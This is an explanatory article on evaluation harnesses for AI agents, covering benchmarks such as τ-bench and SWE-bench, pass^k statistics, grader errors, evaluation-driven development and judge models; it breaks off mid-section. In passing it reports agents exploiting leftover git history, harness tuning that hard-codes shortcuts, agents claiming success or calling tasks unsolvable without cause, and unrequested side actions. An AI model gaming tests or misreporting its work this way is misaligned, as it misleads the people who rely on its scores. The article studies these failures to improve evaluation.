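# Evaluation harnesses for AI agents: judge models, loop detection and the effect of grader errors on measured reliability

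## What is an evaluation harness, and how does it turn an agent's run into a score?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps. It calls tools, such as a search function, a database query or a command line, and uses the results to choose its next step. An evaluation harness is software that sets tasks for an agent, runs the agent on them, records each run, grades the result and combines the grades into a score. Harnesses produce both the published success rates for agents and the private numbers that engineering teams use to decide whether a new version is ready for customers.

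Testing a language model on its own needs a simpler setup than testing an agent. The tester sends a prompt, gets an answer and compares it with the right one. An agent acts on an external system, such as a code repository or a booking system, and may take dozens of steps, any of which can go wrong. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) likens testing a model to examining an engine, and testing an agent to examining the whole car under various driving conditions.

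The evaluation harness is separate from the agent harness, or scaffold, which is the program that turns a model into an agent. The scaffold includes the prompts, tools and memory, and the control loop that feeds each tool result back to the model. The evaluation harness tests the model and scaffold as one unit, a point Anthropic also makes in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. The scaffold can greatly affect the score. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software bugs, GPT-4 scored 2.7% with an early scaffold built on document retrieval and 28.3% with another, CodeR, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). A score reported with only the model's name is therefore incomplete.

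### One trial, from request to verdict

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of simulated customer service in which agents handle requests such as changing a flight. One of its airline records is a business-class round trip from Dallas to Los Angeles, leaving on 22 May 2024 and returning on 26 May. Suppose the customer asks the agent to move the return flight to 27 May.

The **task** consists of a starting database, a request and a criterion for success. In τ-bench, a second language model plays the customer, following an instruction that the agent never sees. The agent gets tools and a policy document. In the airline tasks, the policy forbids changes to basic economy flights. Other bookings can change as long as the origin, destination and trip type stay the same, and the agent must describe the change in detail and get an explicit "yes" before it writes anything to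 the database.

A **trial** is one attempt at the task. In one possible trial, the agent asks for the customer's user ID and reservation number and looks up the booking with `get_reservation_details`. The booking is business class, so the policy allows the change. The agent searches for flights on 27 May and offers one, and the customer agrees and names a card for the fare difference. The agent then calls `update_reservation_flights`, which rewrites the record, and tells the customer that the return flight is now on the 27th. The simulated customer sends a stop signal and the trial ends.

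The harness now has the **transcript**, which is the full record of messages, tool calls and tool results, and the **outcome**, which is the state of the database at the end. The two may not match. If an agent skipped the last tool call and announced success anyway, the transcript would read well but the booking would still be dated 26 May. Anthropic gives nearly the same example, in which an agent may end with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

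The **grader** is whatever turns the trial into a verdict. Here it is a script that compares the outcome with an **answer key**. For each task, τ-bench stores the reference write actions, meaning the tool calls that should change the database. The example has just one, a call to `update_reservation_flights` with the right reservation, flights and payment card. Running the reference actions on a clean copy of the database gives the correct end state, and the agent passes this check if its own database is identical. Lookups don't count, so the agent may search once or ten times.

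A grader can also be a judge model (a language model that reads the trial and scores it) or a person. Anthropic recommends using code where possible, judge models where the task needs more flexibility, and people sparingly, mostly to check the other two.

### How four benchmarks grade

The best-known agent benchmarks rely mostly on scripts, though the scripts look at quite different things.

SWE-bench Verified grades an agent's code by running tests. Each task comes from a resolved issue (a bug report or feature request) in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and must edit the code to resolve the issue. The harness applies the edit and runs two sets of tests that the agent has not seen. "Fail-to-pass" tests failed on the old code and passed with the human developers' fix, so they check that the problem is gone.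 "Pass-to-pass" tests passed on both versions, so they check that the agent broke nothing else. The trial passes only if every test passes. In the original *SWE-bench* set of 2,294 tasks (Jimenez, Yang et al., 2023), each task has at least one fail-to-pass test, and the median task has 51 further tests of existing behaviour.

"Verified" refers to the 500 tasks that OpenAI kept after 93 software developers screened a larger sample for vague descriptions and unfair tests. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page uses only the 484 that Epoch has validated on its own infrastructure, so two percentages under the same benchmark name can have different denominators. OpenAI has since stopped using the benchmark because, according to its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), some tests reject correct fixes and models had seen some of the problems and solutions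 in training.

τ-bench multiplies two checks, each worth 0 or 1:

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$$

The first factor is the database comparison from the flight example. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain every piece of information the customer needed. In one retail task, the customer can either return a water bottle or exchange two other items and wants to know the savings both ways, so the strings "54.04" and "41.64" must both appear in the agent's messages. Comparing whole databases is fair only if the task has a single correct end state. If the instruction left out the preferred payment method, the simulated customer might pick a different card each time, and the databases would differ through no fault of the agent. Yao and colleagues therefore ran trials, read them and rewrote the instructions until they could find no ambiguity.

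The successor benchmark, *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), gives tools to the customer as well as the agent, such as a switch for airplane mode on a simulated phone. It also allows more kinds of checks. A task may test a single condition in the final state (such as whether the phone has service), a plain-language statement about the conversation, or whether particular actions appear in the transcript. The telecom tasks use only conditions on the final state.

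*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tests agents that use a web browser on 812 tasks, set on working copies of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a content management system. When a task asks a question, the grader compares the agent's answer with a stored one by exact match, by looking for required text, or by using a judge model to check whether the two mean the same, which handles variants such as "2h58min" and "2:58". When a task requires finding a page or changing something, a program inspects the page or the site's database. *WebChoreArena* (2025), which applies the same protocol to more tedious web tasks, names the page checks separately. One compares the final web address with the correct one, and another checks the contents of particular page elements.

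*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to a whole computer. It runs 369 tasks in virtual machines, and each task has its own checking script. When the agent stops, the harness tidies up, for example by saving an open file, then collects the evidence and runs the script on it. If the task was to delete Amazon's cookies, the script checks whether any remain in the browser. The benchmark uses 134 different evaluation functions, some of which award partial credit. Some tasks are deliberately impossible, and the agent scores on them only by declaring them infeasible.

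Almost all of these graders check only the agent's final result, not the steps it took. Zhou and colleagues argue that comparing an agent's actions with a reference sequence penalises valid alternative routes, and Anthropic likewise found checks on the exact order of tool calls too brittle. But grading only the result can miss policy violations. If the airline agent changes the flight without waiting for the customer's "yes", the database is still identical to the correct one and the reward is 1. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a reward of 1 may be necessary but not sufficient for real success.

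### From verdicts to a score

The simplest score is the share of trials that pass, averaged over tasks. Agents are erratic, though, and may solve a task on Monday and fail it on Tuesday, so harnesses often run each task several times. Two statistics then describe different things. **pass@k** is the probability that at least one of *k* trials succeeds, and **pass^k** (read "pass hat k") is the probability that all *k* succeed. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability *p*, independently each time, then

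$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k$$

Anthropic gives the example of an agent with a 75% success rate and three trials. The chance that all three succeed is 0.75³, or about 42%, and the chance that at least one does is about 98%. A programmer who can generate three patches and keep whichever works would care about the 98%, while an airline would care about the 42%, since each customer gets one attempt and expects it to work.

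In practice nobody knows *p*. Yao and colleagues estimate pass^k from *n* trials of a task, *c* of which passed, by asking what fraction of the possible groups of *k* trials contain only passes:

$$\text{pass}^k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right]$$

If an agent passes three of four trials and *k* = 3, the estimate is 25%, because only one of the four possible groups of three trials excludes the failure. Cubing the observed 75% pass rate would give 42% again, but powers of an estimated rate are too high on average, so the formula counts groups instead.

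Pass^k is calculated for each task first and then averaged over tasks, and this order affects the result. Suppose an agent always solves one task and solves another half the time. Its average success rate is 75%, but its pass^3 is the average of 1 and 0.125, or 56%. τ-bench's results show the same effect. GPT-4o, the strongest model in the 2024 experiments, passed about 61% of retail trials and had a pass^8 just under 25%. If every task had been equally hard for it, its pass^8 would have been 0.61⁸, or about 2%. The model must therefore have solved a fair number of tasks nearly every time and failed others most of the time, which the 61% average alone doesn't show.

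### When the verdict is wrong

In all of these formulas *c* is the number of trials that the grader passed. That is the same as the number of trials in which the agent succeeded only if the grader makes no mistakes. Suppose it does make some, and that someone has established the true result of 20 trials by other means:

| | Grader passes the trial | Grader fails the trial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Agent succeeded** (10 trials) | 9 true acceptances | 1 false rejection |
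| **Agent failed** (10 trials) | 3 false acceptances | 7 true rejections |

Three rates follow from the table.

- The **true acceptance rate** is the share of real successes that the grader passes: 9 out of 10, or 90%.
- The **false acceptance rate** is the share of real failures that it passes: 3 out of 10, or 30%.
- **Precision** is the share of passed trials that were real successes: 9 out of 12, or 75%.

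The harness would report a success rate of 12 in 20, or 60%, for an agent whose true rate is 50%.

Precision depends on the agent as well as the grader. If the same grader scored a weaker agent that succeeds in 10 of 50 trials, it would still pass 9 of the 10 successes, but it would also pass 12 of the 40 failures, and precision would drop to 9 in 21, or 43%. A grader that looks trustworthy on a strong agent can therefore be unreliable on a weak one. Errors can also cancel out in the reported success rate. If the grader in the table had wrongly rejected three successes instead of one, it would have reported the true rate of 50% even though six of its 20 verdicts were wrong.

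The harness has only the verdicts, so somebody has to fill in this table by finding out what really happened, usually by reading transcripts. Yao and colleagues did this for 40 failed GPT-4o trials in the retail tasks and traced four of them to typos or ambiguities in the simulated customer's instructions. Anthropic describes a case from τ²-bench in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the task's designers had planned for, but the grader marked the run as a failure. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) treats the whole evaluation pipeline as an instrument because a recorded failure may come from an ambiguous task or a broken harness even when the agent was capable.

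Every number a harness reports, from a success rate to pass^k or a comparison between two versions of an agent, is calculated from verdicts and depends on those verdicts being right. Running more trials averages out random variation in the agent's performance, but it doesn't correct for a test that rejects the same correct fix every time. Benchmarks without such tests are hard to find. When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, to other developers. It then audited SWE-Bench Pro too, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

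## How do teams build agents around evaluations?

In evaluation-driven development, a team builds an agent around a suite of tasks from its own product and reruns them whenever someone changes the agent. An airline deciding whether its booking agent is ready for customers needs such a suite, because SWE-bench scores are little help with that decision.

Teams usually add a task to their evaluation suite when the agent fails. Suppose a customer complains that the agent moved her return flight before she had agreed to the new fare. An engineer turns the complaint into a task with a starting database, a simulated customer who wants to hear the price before deciding, and a grader. A database comparison would miss this fault, so the grader has to check that the customer says "yes" before the agent makes the call that changes the booking. The engineer also writes a **reference solution**, a worked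 answer that passes the grader, to prove that the task is solvable. The team then runs the whole suite on every new prompt, tool or model, and can ship the new version if it passes the flight task and does no worse on the other tasks.

### Origins in software testing

In test-driven development, programmers write a failing test, then write code until it passes. Xia, Lu and colleagues (2024) adapted this practice for agents in *Evaluation-Driven Development of LLM Agents*. They argued that test-driven development assumes fixed requirements and ends at release, whereas an agent may have several acceptable answers to one request, and its users, tools and data keep changing after launch. They also reviewed 134 academic sources on evaluation and 27 from outside academia. Only 29% of the academic sources reported using the results to improve the agent's design, compared with 81% of the non-academic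 ones.

Their process has four steps. The team first writes an evaluation plan based on the users' goals, the legal requirements and the agent's design, and ranks possible failures by how much harm they would do. It then collects test cases from existing benchmarks, from experts in the field and, where real data is scarce, from a language model that invents examples. Next it evaluates the agent offline, under controlled conditions, and online, in live use. Finally it acts on the results. Some fixes happen while the agent runs, such as switching to another tool when one keeps failing, and others require redevelopment, such as a new retrieval system or a different model.

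A three-layer architecture supports this process. The supply chain layer covers the work before release, including choosing a model and storing test cases and offline results. The agent layer is the running agent with its memory, planning, tools and guardrails (checks that block unsafe actions). The operation layer monitors the live agent, feeds its findings back into the other two layers and refers doubtful cases to people.

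Xia and colleagues tried the process on one product, an assistant for tax professionals in Australia, and were involved mostly before deployment. They therefore tested the online half of the process, its main departure from test-driven development, in little more than a pilot under simulated conditions. They also had no comparison team using a different process.

### Writing the first tasks

Anthropic's January 2026 guide recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, which a team can find in its bug tracker, its support queue and the checks its developers already do by hand. This is enough at first because changes to a new agent tend to have large effects. As a rough calculation, if two versions each pass about half of 40 tasks, with one trial per task, the standard error of the difference is about 11 points, so only a gap of 22 points or so stands out clearly from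 chance. Running both versions on the same tasks reduces the gap needed somewhat. A fix that raises an agent's pass rate from 40% to 70% would show up, but detecting a three-point improvement to a mature agent takes many more tasks or trials.

Practitioners disagree about when to start writing evaluations. Anthropic favours starting early and even writing tasks for abilities that the agent doesn't have yet. *Should I practice eval-driven development?* (Husain and Shankar, 2025) answers "Generally no" to writing evaluators before features, because a language model can fail in so many ways that nobody can guess which ones will matter. Husain and Shankar would write evaluators for errors that someone has already found, except when a constraint is already known. The airline's rule about getting a "yes" is presumably such a constraint. Both sides want most tasks to come from observed failures,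 which narrows the disagreement.

A task needs a clear criterion, whatever its source. Anthropic considers a criterion clear if two experts, working separately, would reach the same verdict on a trial. The reference solution then confirms that at least one answer passes the grader, but it can't show that the task description is fair. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, found that a task could require a script without specifying where to save it, while the tests checked only one location. A reference solution saved there would pass, but an agent that saved its script elsewhere would fail through no fault of its own. Anthropic therefore treats a 0% pass rate over many trials by a leading model as a probable sign of a broken task. Its own model scored far too low on the benchmark CORE-Bench until a researcher found faults in the grading and the tasks.

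The suite also needs cases where a behaviour should not occur. When Anthropic built web search into its Claude app, the team wrote questions that call for a search, such as the weather, and questions that Claude should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. With only the first kind, an agent that searched for everything would get a perfect score, and a team that tuned its prompts on those questions would tend to make its agent search too often. Anthropic says that getting the balance right took many rounds of changes to both the prompts and the tests.

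Every trial has to start from a clean environment. In some internal evaluations, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the git history (the log of changes to the code) left over from earlier trials. Trials that share a machine can also run short of memory and fail together. This lowers scores, and formulas that treat trials as independent, such as pass^k, no longer measure the agent's reliability accurately.

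Clean starts are harder to arrange when the agent works on live systems. *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust*, an article from Arize, which sells monitoring software for agents, reports a talk by Marius Buleandra of Anthropic. One startup he worked with was building an agent to diagnose and repair computer infrastructure. The team hoped for a shortcut to a test environment, but had to simulate a cluster of machines, fill it with realistic data, reproduce past incidents and make it possible to rewind the whole simulation to a known point.

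### Capability suites and regression suites

A **regression suite** contains tasks that the agent already handles. Its pass rate should stay close to 100%, and a drop means something has broken. A **capability suite** contains tasks that the agent often fails, which leaves room to measure improvement. Once the agent is good at a capability task, the team moves it into the regression suite to check that the agent can still do it reliably.

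Gemini CLI, Google's open-source coding agent, has an explicit rule for a similar promotion. According to its *Behavioral Evaluations & EDK Guide*, a new test starts with the label `USUALLY_PASSES`, and the test's author runs it at least three times before submitting it. It can become `ALWAYS_PASSES` only after nightly runs have shown that it is stable. Three runs alone would be weak evidence, since a test that passes 80% of the time will pass all three about half the time.

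A test suite can fail often even when each test is stable. If an agent passes each of 40 regression tasks 98% of the time, it passes all 40 in only 45% of runs. A team that blocked a release whenever any task failed would reject an unchanged agent more often than not. Mullen and Gunderman, engineers at Google, therefore advise in *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (2026) against blocking a code change on one run. They prefer to run evaluations in batches and track the combined pass rate over time.

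The regression suite helps a team judge whether a release is safe, and the capability suite helps it judge what it could build next. Anthropic often builds features that work only moderately well, betting that a model due in a few months will do better, and it runs the capability suite on each new model to find out which of those features now work well. This works only if the suite stays hard. Qodo, a startup that makes code review software, was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because Qodo's tests used short, single-attempt coding problems and the model's gains were on longer tasks. Qodo had to build new evaluations to see those gains.

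### Small tests of behaviour

Teams that rely on end-to-end benchmarks, Mullen and Gunderman complain, watch a composite score move by a few points and have no idea why. They recommend adding small behavioural tests, each of which checks one observable action. Does the agent ask a question when the request is vague? Does it run the validator after editing a build file? Their sample test asks for the weather in Mountain View, California, and passes if the agent called the search tool. When a test like this fails, the engineer knows at once which behaviour has changed. (The sample would need a partner like Anthropic's question about Apple, since an agent that always searches would pass it.)

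This approach is in some tension with Anthropic's finding that checks on the sequence of tool calls reject valid solutions. Mullen and Gunderman address this by varying the checks by task. They check strictly for the expected action where there is one sensible way to proceed, and use looser checks on the result, including judge models, for complex tasks. They also keep the end-to-end benchmarks, which are still needed because an agent could ask every question it should and run every validator, and still write code that doesn't work.

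Mullen and Gunderman would delay all of this until the agent is good enough for its developers to use in their daily work. Until then, they would follow hunches and experiment. Anthropic advises starting earlier, although it also grants that manual testing and intuition can take a team surprisingly far at first.

### Reading the transcripts

Buleandra compared a newer model with its predecessor on an evaluation for an AI data analyst. The newer model scored nine points higher, a large enough difference to report to Anthropic's researchers as a real gain in capability. Before sending the result, he read the transcripts. The newer model often added LIMIT clauses to its database queries, which cap the number of rows returned. This is reasonable in general, but here it happened to avoid a defect in the harness that the older model kept running into. When Buleandra fixed the defect, much of the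 gain disappeared.

More trials would not have helped, because the model added the clauses consistently. The task descriptions and pass rates did not reveal the problem either. Buleandra found it by comparing the two models' transcripts to see where they diverged. Anthropic also makes it a rule not to take a score at face value until someone has looked into the evaluation and read some transcripts.

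The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests models for dangerous capabilities, has done this on a larger scale. Its *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* covers 6,390 attempts at 71 hacking exercises by agents built on nine models, with ten attempts per model at each exercise. Many of the failures had little to do with hacking skill. One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and another set off its provider's policy filter in 30%. Several gave up easily on hard tasks, and in about 30% of their messages they essentially said the task was unsolvable. Two agents called a tool on fewer than half of their turns, although they had instructions to call one every turn. A pass rate counts all of these as failures, so a reader who treated it as a measure of the models' ability would underestimate them.

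Reading at this scale is slow, since many of the Institute's transcripts were as long as a novel. Arize suggests having a cheaper model group similar runs, tag recurring failures and flag odd sequences of tool calls, so that people read only the parts most likely to explain a change in the score. Arize still leaves the final interpretation to a person who knows the product and the harness.

### What the practice costs

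Husain, quoted in Willison (2025), says error analysis and evaluation take up 60–80% of development time in the projects he has worked on. This includes finding out what is wrong with the product, which a team would have to do anyway, so the evaluation suite adds less time than that, though still a substantial amount. Bolt, whose agent builds apps, took three months to set up its evaluation system. Anthropic found that maintenance went best when a dedicated team owned the infrastructure and product teams contributed the tasks.

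Computing adds further costs, because one development cycle may involve dozens of benchmark runs. *EarlyEval* (2026) proposes stopping trials early, using a predictor trained on other agents' transcripts to estimate whether a trial will pass. On one benchmark, the early-stopped scores ranked 16 agents almost exactly as full runs did (a rank correlation of 0.991). However, a regression suite is meant to catch small failures, such as a prompt change that breaks two tasks out of 50, and these are harder to detect than differences in rank between whole agents.

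### Fitting the agent to the suite

A team that keeps changing its agent until the suite passes may end up with an agent that does well only on that suite. The best evidence comes from harness evolution, which automates this cycle. Over many rounds, a language model reads the transcripts and scores, edits the agent's prompts, tools and code, and reruns the tasks. The procedure then keeps the best-scoring version.

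Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, worked out where the resulting gains come from. Write *S* for the score on the tasks used for tuning, *H*₀ for the original agent harness and *Ĥ* for the tuned one. They built two more versions for comparison. One is the original harness with as much computation as the tuned one uses, for example by running it several times and taking a majority vote. The other is the tuned harness with every detected shortcut disabled. The gain then splits into three parts:

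$$\underbrace{S(\hat H)-S(\hat H^{\text{neutral}})}_{\text{overfitting}}+\underbrace{S(H_0^{\text{scale}})-S(H_0)}_{\text{extra computation}}+\underbrace{S(\hat H^{\text{neutral}})-S(H_0^{\text{scale}})}_{\text{remainder}}$$

In one case, a small Qwen model gained 51.4 points on a set of mathematics problems. About 40 of those points came from overfitting, about six came from extra computation, and about six may have been real improvement. Across the 21 settings with a statistically significant gain, overfitting accounted for an average of 54% of the gain and extra computation for 14%. The most extreme example was on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, where the tuned harness grew from 66 lines of code to 503 and solved every task. It no longer called the language model and instead used a table of likely locations for 47 kinds of object.

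The remaining gain is only an upper limit on real improvement, because some shortcuts escape detection. On SWE-bench Verified, two tuned harnesses had gains with no detectable overfitting or extra computation, but both did worse than the original harness on tasks held back from the tuning.

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tuned harnesses on 45 Terminal-Bench tasks, used 10 more to choose the best version and tested it on the remaining 34, which they had held back. Averaged over three models, the pass rate was 63.2% both before and after tuning. Each model ran the 34 tasks twice, so a single trial moves its score by about 1.5 points. The experiment could therefore have missed a small improvement, but it rules out the large ones that developers hope for.

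Other results show that some of the gains from tuning a harness on a suite carry over to other models and tasks, but shrink as the work gets less like the suite. *HarnessCompass* (2026) tuned a harness with GPT-5.4 and then moved it, unchanged, to Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose pass rate on held-out tasks rose from 70.2% to 73.6%. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), a harness tuned on three system optimisation tasks gained 0.12 on those tasks, 0.06 on others of the same family and 0.03 with a different model, with no clear gain on unrelated families.

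Human engineers make fewer edits than an automated search and are unlikely to hard-code task details such as where the tomatoes are. But they face a milder form of the same temptation each time they reword a prompt to get one failing task to pass. Teams can guard against this by holding back some tasks during development and using them only to check a release. This helps less if the held-out tasks share the quirks of the visible ones, and Ding and colleagues found that a validation set was not enough to prevent overfitting.

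### When the suite no longer matches real use

An agent can pass an honestly built, well-maintained evaluation suite and still get worse for its users. In April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to its coding agent, Claude Code, limiting text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, weeks of internal testing had shown no regressions on the evaluations the team had chosen. By then, users were complaining about the product's quality. While investigating, Anthropic removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. It withdrew the instruction four days after shipping it.

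Another cause of the complaints was a bug in sessions left idle for more than an hour. After the idle period, Claude Code discarded its earlier reasoning on every turn and became forgetful and repetitive. The bug got past code review, unit tests, end-to-end tests and the staff's own use of the product. An ordinary trial would never trigger it, because each trial starts fresh and runs without a break. Isolating trials in this way makes them comparable, but it also removes some of the conditions in which real agents fail.

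Anthropic now runs a broad evaluation suite for every change to the prompt. For changes that might make the agent less capable, it also adds a waiting period and a gradual release, so that problems the suite misses can show up in live use. Suites become outdated as products change, and Arize recommends going back to live transcripts for new tasks after each new model, tool or group of users.

### How much of this advice has anyone tested?

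Most of the advice on building agents around evaluations comes from practitioners at companies that sell models or evaluation tools, and these companies tend to publish what worked. It isn't clear how many teams follow it. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the builders of 86 deployed agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. It found that 74% of the deployed agents relied mainly on people to check the work, and that 75% of teams had no formal benchmark and used expert feedback or live comparisons between versions. The sample leans towards the researchers' own contacts, and habits may have changed since. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (2026), which examined 157 open-source agent projects, also starts from the premise that little is known about what developers do in practice.

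No published experiment seems to compare teams that build agents around an evaluation suite with similar teams that work without one. The closest is a laboratory study of prompt writing. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (Lee and Kahng, 2025) gave 16 people a tool that suggests difficult inputs, asks the user to explain each failure and adds it to a growing test set. Compared with a baseline tool, it led people to write more specific prompts, build larger test sets and get model behaviour closer to what they intended. Writing prompts in a laboratory is very different from maintaining an agent at a company for a year.

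Firmer evidence supports a more modest point, that apparent improvements can do harm and a small suite can catch them. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) tested five versions of a prompt on two small language models, with 30 test cases for each of three kinds of task. Prompts that specified the output format more firmly helped both models extract data. But adding generic rules to the prompt for answering questions from documents with citations reduced the number of cases one model passed from 26 of 30 to nine. These were single-step tasks rather than agent runs, but a drop that size would be hard to miss even in a starter suite of 30 tasks.

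## How does a judge model score an agent's run?

A judge model receives a record of the run and a prompt that defines success, and it returns a verdict, usually with reasons. Teams use one for criteria that a script can't check, such as whether the agent explained a refund clearly. A script can confirm that the database contains a refund of the right amount, and it gives the same answer every time and costs almost nothing to run. A judge model costs more and may grade the same run differently a second time, and people need to check its verdicts.

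One task can use several graders. In an example from Anthropic, a support agent has to refund a frustrated customer. Scripts check that the ticket is closed, that the refund went through and that the conversation took at most ten turns. A judge model grades the transcript on whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly and based its answer on the policy it had looked up. The team can require a pass from every grader or add up weighted scores and set a threshold. With a weighted total, an agent that communicates well might pass without issuing the refund, so essential checks are safer as separate requirements.

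People grade a sample of the runs the judge model scored, and the team revises the judge's prompt where its verdicts differ from the human grades. Descript, whose agent edits videos, started with manual grading and later moved to judge models. Its product team supplies the criteria, and people periodically check the judges.

### Outcomes, transcripts and single steps

Most judges pass or fail the whole run, and the harness averages these results into a success rate. A judge can detect only the faults that are visible in the parts of the run it reads. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested this on a simulated support desk. A scripted agent handled every request correctly, and a program then copied its runs and inserted one fault into each copy. In one type of fault, the agent issued a refund without first checking that the customer was eligible, but its reply to the customer was identical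 to the one in the correct run.

Four of the six fault types left the reply unchanged. A small open model that read only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often because the text was identical. When Mohammadi showed the same model every step and told it to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of 100 correct runs. A stronger model could not distinguish faulty runs from correct ones by reading only the request and the reply, since that text contains no trace of the fault.

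However, the judge still missed errors even when it read the whole transcript. In another type of fault, the agent added an invented sentence to its reply, such as a claim to have cancelled a subscription that appears nowhere in the run. The step-checking judge caught one of the four invented sentences every time, but caught the other three only once in 42 cases. It checked the procedure, as instructed, and mostly accepted the reply without checking it. These rates come from one small model, but they suggest that teams should explicitly ask the judge to check the reply as well as the steps.

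Judges can also grade single steps, often to find where a failed run went wrong. *AgentAtlas* (2026) defines the critical step as the agent's first decision that introduces an error it can't recover from. Finding that step is much harder than noticing that something failed. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that on one set of runs in which several agents work together, GPT-4o named the responsible agent in about 60% of cases but the right step in only 7%.

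Many steps are neither right nor wrong. An agent may open a file that turns out to be irrelevant, which is harmless and may have been sensible. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) therefore has a neutral label for exploratory steps. Judges struggled to tell these steps from errors and leaned towards positive labels. A judge with this bias can still have high accuracy because errors are rare. In the human-labelled runs of *SeekJudge* (2026), about 500 of roughly 5,000 steps are errors, so a judge that approved every step would be about 90% accurate. The *SeekJudge* benchmark instead measures precision and recall on the faulty steps.

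A judge can also choose between attempts. Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, had an agent try each task several times, then picked the attempt that their judge had passed with the most confidence, or a random one if it had passed none. Picking from five attempts with this judge worked as well as picking from eight with competing judges. A coding team can also use a judge to pick among candidate patches, and an agent can use one to compare possible next actions before acting. The final score then needs to come from a different grader, because the selection favours attempts that the judge wrongly passes.

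### What three judges of computer-use agents see

Computer-use agents operate software by viewing the screen, clicking and typing. A run can produce dozens of screenshots, and the judge's designer has to choose which ones to give the judge.

In *WebVoyager*, He, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4V the task, the agent's final answer and the last few screenshots. GPT-4V's agreement with people rose from 75% with one screenshot to 85% with every screenshot from the run. But a long run can contain more screenshots than a model can handle well, so in *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) designed WebJudge to use only the most relevant ones. WebJudge lists the key points of the task, such as the location and minimum rating in a restaurant search, then rates every screenshot from 1 to 5 for relevance. It bases its verdict on the key points, the best-rated screenshots and the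 list of actions.

Microsoft's Universal Verifier selects screenshots separately for each criterion (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026, *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*).

| | WebVoyager judge | WebJudge | Universal Verifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Standard of success** | The task text | Key points from the task | Criteria with points, written from the task |
| **Screenshots** | All, or the last 30 if there are too many | Those most relevant to the task | Those most relevant to each criterion |
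| **List of actions** | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Agent's final answer** | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Result** | Pass or fail | Pass or fail | Process score, pass or fail, and diagnosis |

Published descriptions of WebJudge differ on how many screenshots it keeps, which could affect its verdicts. According to *FocusMem* (2026), the official settings keep up to 50 screenshots with a rating of 3 or more. Rosset and colleagues list a cap of five in their comparison, but elsewhere they put the number at about 30 to 50.

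Xue and colleagues left out the final answer because some agents don't give one and because the answers often contain false claims. This prevents those claims from leading the judge to pass a failed run, but it also hides some failures. In one run that Rosset and colleagues' annotators graded, the agent found the right page of neighbourhood maps for Brooklyn and extracted their names, but never gave the user the list. A judge that doesn't read the answer can't detect this failure. The Universal Verifier reads the answer and checks everything in it against the screenshots.

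### The Universal Verifier, step by step

One of Rosset and colleagues' examples is a shopping task. The agent has to look up which men's face wash GQ or Men's Health ranks highest, then order it from Amazon. After the run ends, the verifier works through these stages:

1. It writes the criteria from the task alone, without seeing the run, and gives each a maximum number of points. Here the agent must identify the face wash, find it on Amazon, and take the purchase up to the "critical point", the last step before a commitment that needs the user's permission. The verifier also makes a provisional score from the list of actions, without screenshots.
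2. It rates every screenshot for relevance to every criterion and keeps the top few for each. The ratings tend to form a staircase, with later screenshots bearing on later criteria. In a tie the later screenshot wins, since it probably shows the more current state.
3. It extracts evidence by writing down what each selected screenshot shows about its criterion.
4. It resolves conditional criteria. If the task is to buy organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if the shop has no organic ones, only one of the two purchases can count. The verifier drops the criterion whose condition didn't arise and checks its other assumptions against the evidence.
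5. It rescores every criterion with the screenshots, which overrule the agent's own account. In the face wash run, the agent lost a point for writing the brand name "Cardon" as "Caron". Differences from the provisional score help to expose claims with no visible basis.
6. It searches for side effects that nobody requested. In another run, the user had only asked for a comparison of shipping options for a car part, and the agent put the part in the shopping cart.
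7. It gives an outcome verdict by asking whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. Such a user would forgive an agent for rounding $5.95 to $6, but not for buying an unwanted warranty.
8. It makes a diagnosis, which assigns each failure to a category, such as hallucination or wrong selection, and names the step where it happened.

For a typical run with 47 screenshots and three criteria, this takes 65 model calls, 47 of them to rate screenshots, while the WebVoyager judge needs one call. The rating calls can run in parallel on a smaller model, so the delay increases less than the number of calls does.

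The verifier's prompts, about 2,000 lines in total, also contain many decisions about what users want. For instance, Rosset and colleagues assume that someone who asks for a restaurant table on one booking site mainly wants the table and would accept another site. A stricter judge could fail a run that used another site, even if both judges read the evidence correctly. Teams that use someone else's judge therefore need to check that they agree with its definition of success.

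### Process and outcome scores

The process score measures how well the agent did what was in its power. It is the number of points earned divided by the number available:

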